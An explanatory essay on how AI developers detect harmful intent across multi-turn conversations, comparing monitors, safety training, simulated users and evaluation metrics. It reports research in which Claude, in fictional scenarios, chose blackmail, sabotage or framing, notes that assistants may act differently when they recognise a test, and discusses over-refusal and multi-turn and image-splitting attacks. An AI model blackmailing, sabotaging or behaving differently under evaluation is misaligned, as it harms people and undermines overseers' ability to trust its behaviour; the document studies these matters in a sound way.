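Training can reduce the problem. When Karne trained a guardrail on all three wordings of each request, alongside harmless requests written in the same three ways, the share of answered requests that it caught rose from 24% to 89%. However, adding alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for testing over-refusal, taught the guardrail to treat indirect wording as a sign of innocence, and it lost its gains on other test sets. All of TrajSafe's benign scenarios come from OR-Bench and its malicious ones come from elsewhere, so it may have learned partly to tell the collections apart. TurnGate's matched conversations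 make that shortcut harder.

### Training the assistant itself

Instead of adding a monitor, a developer can try to build the judgement into the assistant. One way is to have experts write a policy and train the assistant to apply it, as OpenAI did with advice from mental health specialists for ChatGPT's 2026 safeguards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI gets a written policy into a model:

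1. They attach the relevant policy to a user's request and tell a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers.
4. They train the assistant on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leave out the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

The assistant learns to choose between a full answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply with

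$$r=h\times s,$$

where $h$ now stands for helpfulness and $s$ for safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a good partial answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 and 0. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0. Because the scores multiply, the assistant can't do well by being safe and useless. TrajSafe's reward contains no measure of helpfulness at all and protects harmless users only by discouraging interventions.

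In this training, the safety of the answer matters more than a guess about the user. OpenAI's policy is close to the waiting view, since it depends on whether a reply would make harm materially easier. But if a user clearly states a harmful intention, the policy is that the assistant should refuse even general information it would give to others.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with this method and one with refusal training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the first model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the second's. They found the first model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The requests came from real ChatGPT users, an advantage over both monitors' test sets. But the reward depends only on a prompt and the final reply, so this method doesn't directly teach an assistant when to ask a question or change direction over a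 long conversation.

Anthropic has tried teaching the reasons behind good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

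A smaller set of examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked as well as the larger set and carried over better to other tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

This looks promising for conversations like the one about the gym, where the man needs advice about what he is planning and no list of rules will anticipate the exact situation. But Kutasov and colleagues measured whether Claude itself did something wrong, not whether it recognised when to question a user, and an assistant that can explain why stalking is wrong may still misjudge whether a user is stalking someone.

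### A monitor or better judgement

A developer can replace a monitor without retraining the assistant, use it with several assistants and measure its false alarms separately. A monitor may also do less damage to the assistant's other abilities than safety training does. Qwen3-4B scored 72.1% on MMLU by itself, 71.9% with TrajSafe and 63.1% in a version that its developer had trained to be safer. These scores cover only one model, though, and OpenAI's results show that safety training can make an assistant more helpful.

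Monitors take time to run. In one test, TrajSafe lengthened each turn by 34%, from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds. TrajSafe and TurnGate are both small models for this reason, but a small model may miss things that a stronger assistant would understand. Shen and colleagues found no clear benefit from versions of TurnGate up to four times as large, though they tested this only briefly.

A monitor can be a prompted model with no extra training. Ma and colleagues prompt a model to rate the latest message from 1 to 5. They then raise the score if the earlier conversation or the assistant's last reply looks dangerous, and again if the risk hasn't fallen for three turns. In one test, this cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 100% to 4%. Over-refusal rose only from 9.6% to 12.4%, but they measured it on single prompts, which can't show what an honest user loses when the monitor refuses every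 later message.

The evidence for monitors is currently stronger for stopping technical attacks, where a wrong answer can do great harm and it is possible to say roughly when the user has enough information to cause it. A good response to a person who is angry or in distress depends on tone, on how a question is worded and on what the person says next. The assistant has to handle these itself even if a monitor prompts it, so its own training matters more there. A developer can use both, but Karne's results give reason not to assume that the two will make different mistakes.

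### Learning from users who don't exist

Rewarding a monitor for stopping dangerous users and leaving others alone requires knowing which users are dangerous. TurnGate and TrajSafe simulate users by giving a model a harmful or harmless aim, then treat that aim as the user's true intent. OpenAI's tests of safe completions used real requests, but a model labeled the intent by reading them, so the labels are guesses about what the users intended.

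Ordinary models often refuse to play a malicious user, so Guo and colleagues trained a model to do so on 397 conversations in which the user pursues a harmful goal. They then used the same model to simulate harmless users during TrajSafe's reinforcement learning. This is a flaw because TrajSafe may have learned what harmless people sound like from a model trained to imitate attackers.

Training an assistant against unrealistic simulated users can fail even when the training scores look good. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. A copy trained against a model told to act like a user won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. A copy trained against a model that was itself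 trained on real users' messages won 58%. Using a larger model for the role-play didn't help, and role-played users tended to be too cooperative and to write too tidily.

That study concerned ordinary helpfulness. The problem may be worse with harmful intent, since a developer can collect millions of real messages but rarely finds out what the people who wrote them did next. It may also affect some groups more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries on shopping tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved an assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, and the simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. If the same is true of conversations about anger or fear, a monitor's training data will be least realistic for some of the people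 it is most likely to misread.

*SimulatorArena* (2025), however, which Guo and colleagues cite in support of their own simulations, concludes that simulated users can be an effective and much cheaper substitute for people when researchers evaluate assistants. This is plausible for technical attacks, because the main concern is the information the assistant gives away, which is the same whoever asks for it. Researchers also couldn't ethically collect thousands of real attempts to build a weapon.

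A simulated user has an aim before he types his first message, so the label never changes. A fixed label is much less plausible for a real user such as the man asking about the gym. He may begin heartbroken, grow angrier as he writes, and decide what to do only after reading the assistant's reply. If so, there was no true label at message three for a monitor to learn.

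## Testing whether an assistant steps in well

The man asking about the gym may not have decided what he wanted to do by his third message, but the developer still has to judge whether its assistant treated him well, preferably before thousands of similar people write to it.

Developers have usually sent the assistant a list of forbidden requests, one at a time, and counted how many it refuses, then done the same with harmless requests to measure over-refusal. But if a tester put each of the five messages about the gym into a fresh chat, a good assistant and a careless one would probably both answer all five. A refusal rate also doesn't show when the assistant refused, and it doesn't properly account for a question, a warning or a partial answer.

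### What to measure

A test of early action needs five separate scores, because an assistant can do well on four of them and still treat someone badly:

| Score | What testers record | How an assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether it changed its behaviour at all | It plans the man's evening after he has threatened her |
| Timing | The message at which it acted | It refuses to identify her car after telling him when and where to wait |
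| Severity | How much help it withdrew, and how accusingly | It ends the chat over one bitter remark |
| Recovery | What it did once he explained himself | It keeps refusing after he says she asked him to drop off a box |
| Honesty | Whether it admitted holding back | It pretends that it couldn't find the timetable |

Researchers have measured several of these separately, but no single measure covers all five. Detection lead and TurnGate's scores for early and late blocks measure timing, CarryOnBench measures recovery, and HarmAmp measures whether harmful help builds up over several messages. A test also needs matched benign conversations, because without them an assistant that treats every mention of an ex as a danger sign would score well.

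### Expert guides and rare events

In the method it published in October 2025, OpenAI first writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. Outside clinicians check the definitions, and some write ideal replies. OpenAI then trains the model and measures how often the model's replies fit the guides.

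Live conversations make a poor test by themselves because the important cases are rare. OpenAI's detector found signs of possible suicidal planning in 0.15% of weekly users. If it wrongly flagged one harmless user in 1,000, about two thirds of those it flagged would be false positives. OpenAI therefore also tests models before release on conversations chosen because they tend to produce bad replies. It warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use.

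OpenAI measured its October 2025 update to GPT-5 in three ways. The table shows how much each found that undesired replies had fallen:

| Subject | Automated grading of hard cases | Estimate from live use | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

The automated figures are calculated from OpenAI's pass rates, which rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania. Some of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the others is to be expected, because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Still, the automated scores alone give a much more favorable impression of two of the three subjects.

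The clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but some of the agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If each clinician approved half the replies, $P_e$ would be 50% and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, $P_e$ would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28.

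When experts disagree about one reply in four, a model's 92% score from an automated grader means its replies fit one reading of the guide, and other experts might have read it differently. If clinicians split evenly over whether the assistant should have asked a question, a fair test shouldn't count either choice as an error.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for more subjects. A language model graded the replies, and the *not_unsafe* score is the share that contained nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. The score for threatening harassment, probably the category closest to the gym conversation, rose only from 0.653 to 0.706. The score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925.

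A model could get a very high *not_unsafe* score by refusing everybody, and the addendum doesn't measure over-refusal. A kind question and a cold refusal also get the same score if neither contains anything forbidden.

### Tests in the newest system cards

OpenAI's more recent tests come closer to measuring early action. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation may reveal a harmful intention, but typically no single message does. The model has to notice the signs and calm things down. OpenAI ran these tests with and without *safety context*, a safeguard that combines safety signals from several chats, and found significant gains over earlier models on every set. Running both versions helps separate the model's own judgement from the effect of what it has been told about the user.

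OpenAI also plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, so a model can't look better just by refusing more. Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures. But OpenAI doesn't describe any matched benign versions of the ambiguous conversations, where false alarms are most likely.

To test resistance to multi-turn attacks, OpenAI uses automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a fixed limit. This standard is demanding because a model with a 99% chance of withstanding each attempt has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 independent attempts in a row.

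OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with a new account is unlikely to see this behaviour. OpenAI would need to test separately how Astra treats honest users flagged by mistake.

Anthropic reports its results for single harmful requests, single harmless requests and longer conversations separately. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It rarely refused harmless requests, and over several turns it did about as well as Mythos 5. Safety instructions in Anthropic's own Claude app improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test that bypasses the app may make the model look worse than it is for most users.

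Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. A user who gives a false explanation relies on much the same weakness, though Anthropic's audit covered many other situations.

A pass rate can miss faults that a person would notice. In its July tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, but gave replies that were too long and detailed in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous. In a new set of conversations about elections, Anthropic counted borderline replies as well as failures. Anthropic has since replaced the 5.1 models, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

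### Hateful stories told in pictures

Harm can also build up over a series of pictures. A Nazi children's book from 1936 first shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer, then shows the same couple poor and the lawyer fat and rich. Either picture could pass as an ordinary scene, but together they convey an antisemitic claim.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, tested whether image generators would draw stories like this one panel at a time. They adapted 55 stories from posts on the forum 4chan and divided each into two to five ordinary-looking requests. They used two languages and three visual styles for each story, which made 330 versions. Five image generators attempted each version three times, producing 4,717 sets of pictures from 4,950 attempts. Human annotators judged that more than 80% of each generator's sets conveyed the hateful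 story. The figure for GPT Image 2 was 99.0%.

The team also wrote a harmless counterpart to every version, changing as little as possible. Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4% of the hateful sets, and a strong general-purpose model caught 67.5%. A monitor that read all of the user's requests up to that point caught 97.3% of the hateful sessions and wrongly flagged 1.82% of the harmless ones, or about 6 in 330.

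These results are easier to interpret than results about a possible stalker because the finished story is itself the harm. Annotators can read it without having to guess what the user did afterwards. But the simulated users followed fixed scripts, repeated a refused request only once and never explained themselves. So the test measures whether a monitor acts and how often it raises false alarms, but not how well it recovers.

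### A small test based on the gym conversation

A fixed script wouldn't work for the gym conversation, because a question from the assistant changes what the man writes next. The tester has to decide in advance what each man wants and what he will say if the assistant asks. Four versions are enough to show the main trade-offs:

- In the version with an innocent ending, the man has a box to return. He mentions it only if the assistant asks, and after message five he drops it off and goes home.
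- In the version with a dangerous ending, he plans to wait by her car. If the assistant asks why he wants to know about the gym, he gets annoyed and won't say. In message six he asks which car is hers.
- In the version with an early clarification, he has a box and says so in message four before the assistant asks.
- In the version with a false clarification, he writes exactly the same about a box in message four, but he is lying. In message six he asks which car is hers.

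Three assistants might handle this conversation differently. The first always waits, so it gives him the class time and parking details and refuses only when he asks about her car. The second refuses at message three to discuss her any further, whatever he says afterwards. The third asks at message four what he needs to sort out with her, unless he has already explained. It gives him the time and place only if his reason is believable.

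Each assistant gets 1 penalty point whenever a dangerous man learns when and where to wait. Refusing an honest man costs $w$ points, where $w$ is the weight the tester puts on false alarms, and asking him a question costs a tenth of that. Lower totals are better:

| Assistant | Innocent ending | Dangerous ending | Early clarification | False clarification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $2$ |
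| Refuses at message three | $w$ | 0 | $w$ | 0 | $2w$ |
| Asks at message four | $0.1w$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $1+0.1w$ |

The ranking depends entirely on the weight:

| $w$ | Waits | Refuses | Asks | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.02 | Refuses, asks, waits |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | Asks, waits, refuses |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 3 | Waits, asks, refuses |

Refusing is best when $w$ is below about 0.53, asking is best when it is between about 0.53 and 10, and waiting is best when it is above 10. Two developers who use different values of $w$ could therefore get identical transcripts from this test and disagree about which assistant to release.

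The weight $w$ has to reflect how many users are honest. Half the men in the test are dangerous, but on the invented odds used earlier there are 100 honest men for each dangerous one, so each honest man in the test should count 100 times. If refusing an honest man is 1/500 as bad as telling a dangerous man when and where to wait, $w$ is 0.2. If it is 1/50 as bad, $w$ is 2, and if it is 1/5 as bad, $w$ is 20. Anyone can look up the class time, so telling a dangerous man adds fairly little danger. This supports a higher weight, and so asking or waiting.

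Asking does well here partly because one of the dangerous men refuses to explain himself. If both claimed to have a box, the assistant would tell both of them when to come. The total for asking would then rise to $2+0.1w$, which is worse than the total for waiting, whatever the weight.

The assistant could avoid this by suggesting that he leave the box at the front desk, and by not telling anyone the class time. Suppose this inconveniences an honest man as much as a question does. The total would then be $0.3w$, even if both dangerous men lied. That is lower than the total for refusing at any weight, and lower than the total for waiting as long as $w$ is below about 6.7. How the assistant responds to the answer can therefore matter as much as whether it asks.

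The totals also hide some of the five scores. An assistant that pretended the timetable wouldn't load would get the same total as one that openly declined. Testers should therefore publish each score as well as the total, so readers can apply their own weights.

### What laboratory tests can't show

All four men have fixed aims, as simulated users usually do. The assistant can find out what each man wants by asking him, but it can't make him reconsider, which is one of the main reasons to ask. A tester could add a man whose plans depend on the assistant's reply, but would then have to invent his reactions, and the test would mostly measure the tester's assumptions.

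The assistant may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its separate tests of how well Astra stays within its instructions. The assistant might also recognise a simulated conversation about a gym as a test because it is so tidy.

Human raters introduce a different problem, hindsight bias. Someone who has read message six, in which the man asks which car is hers, will find message three more ominous than it was, and this makes early refusals look wiser. Testers can reduce the bias by hiding everything after the reply they want rated and by mixing in matched benign conversations. They could also measure it by showing the ending to a separate group and comparing the ratings. The public rarely judges a chatbot's replies to a killer without knowing the ending, since those transcripts usually come out only after somebody has died.

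No test can directly observe the harm that an assistant prevents. Suppose it declines to give the class time and nothing happens that evening. The man may have given up a plan, or he may never have had one. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if he harms her after the assistant acts early and 0 if he doesn't, and let $Y_0$ be the same for an assistant that carries on as usual. The harm prevented is

$$Y_0-Y_1,$$

but only one of the two ever happens. A success and a false alarm can therefore leave identical records. Failures are much easier to see, because some of them end in a police investigation or a lawsuit, and this may push companies towards more caution than the evidence supports.

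### Experiments with real users

A field experiment can partly solve this problem by comparing groups. At a given point in a conversation, a company could have its assistant ask a randomly chosen half of users a question and give the rest a plain reply. The company would never learn what any one user would have done otherwise, but it could estimate the average difference between the groups.

Suppose 1% of the men who send messages like these go on to threaten or hurt a former partner, and a question from the assistant reduces that to 0.8%. OpenAI would need about 35,000 men in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT may well have enough users for that, but OpenAI normally has no way to learn what they do after the conversation ends.

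The company would have to rely on what it can see, such as whether a user explains himself, rewords his request, tries again in a new chat or opens a link to a helpline. These signs are all ambiguous. For example, a man who stops asking for the gym's timetable may have calmed down, or he may have found it elsewhere.

It would also be wrong to give a likely stalker extra help for the sake of an experiment. Companies should randomise only between responses they already consider acceptable, such as a gentle question and a plain statement of what the assistant won't do.

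### False alarm rates and appeals

To estimate a false alarm rate, a company needs reviewers to read random samples of the conversations in which its assistant stepped in and those in which it didn't. Like the assistant, reviewers won't know what the users intended, but they can judge whether caution was reasonable given what the assistant had read. Looking for missed cases takes far more work because, if 1 conversation in 10,000 is heading towards harm, a sample of 10,000 that the assistant left alone will contain about one missed case at most.

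Companies sometimes publish comparisons instead of rates. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A security researcher can use this to help choose a model, but not to estimate how often it will block her by mistake.

Appeals reveal some mistakes. Suppose a company pauses 10,000 accounts, 200 people appeal and 100 of them win. If the company decided those appeals correctly, at least 1% of the pauses were mistakes. The true share could be much higher because many people don't bother to appeal, but the 50% success rate among appeals doesn't mean that half of all the pauses were wrong.

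### Outside audits

Outsiders can run useful tests without a company's cooperation. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched its teenage version on 18 August. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute considered warranted, and some protections had become worse. A comparison like this can't separate the effects of the new features from those of other changes OpenAI made at about the same time, but it does test the responses teenagers would receive.

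Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes testers' attempts to trigger a parental alert on the new accounts where none arrived. One tester posed as a 13-year-old and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes. The testers also tried conversations of 30 minutes and an hour.

Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that the alerts depend on accumulated history, not on how serious a teenager's words are. If so, ChatGPT's alerts can miss a plain statement of intent. An auditor who used only new accounts would have concluded that the alerts never worked.

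The institute receives money from industry, including makers of products it rates, and says it keeps complete editorial independence. Like any auditor without access to company records, it can show that alerts failed to arrive in its own tests, but it can't count how many parents of real teenagers received a false alert.

### What OpenAI's safety report would supply

OpenAI's Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could provide some of the missing evidence. According to Rijo, OpenAI has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, with examples and "relevant data". It hasn't listed the measurements it will publish:

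| Evidence | Promised for the report? |
|---|---|
| How OpenAI trains its systems | Yes |
| Examples of violence-related harm | Yes, anonymised |
| Data on how well safeguards work | Yes, but OpenAI chooses which data |
| Numbers of banned accounts and automatically ended chats | No |
| False alarm rates | No |
| Appeals and their results | No |
| Field experiments | No |
| An outside audit | No |

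The first edition will cover July to December 2026, so it can include at most two months of the safeguards that OpenAI announced at the end of October.

OpenAI already publishes detailed counts on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation between January and June 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. It should be no harder to count the chats that ChatGPT ended, the accounts OpenAI paused and the appeals that users won. Estimating how many of those users meant no harm would require the random samples and reviewers described above.
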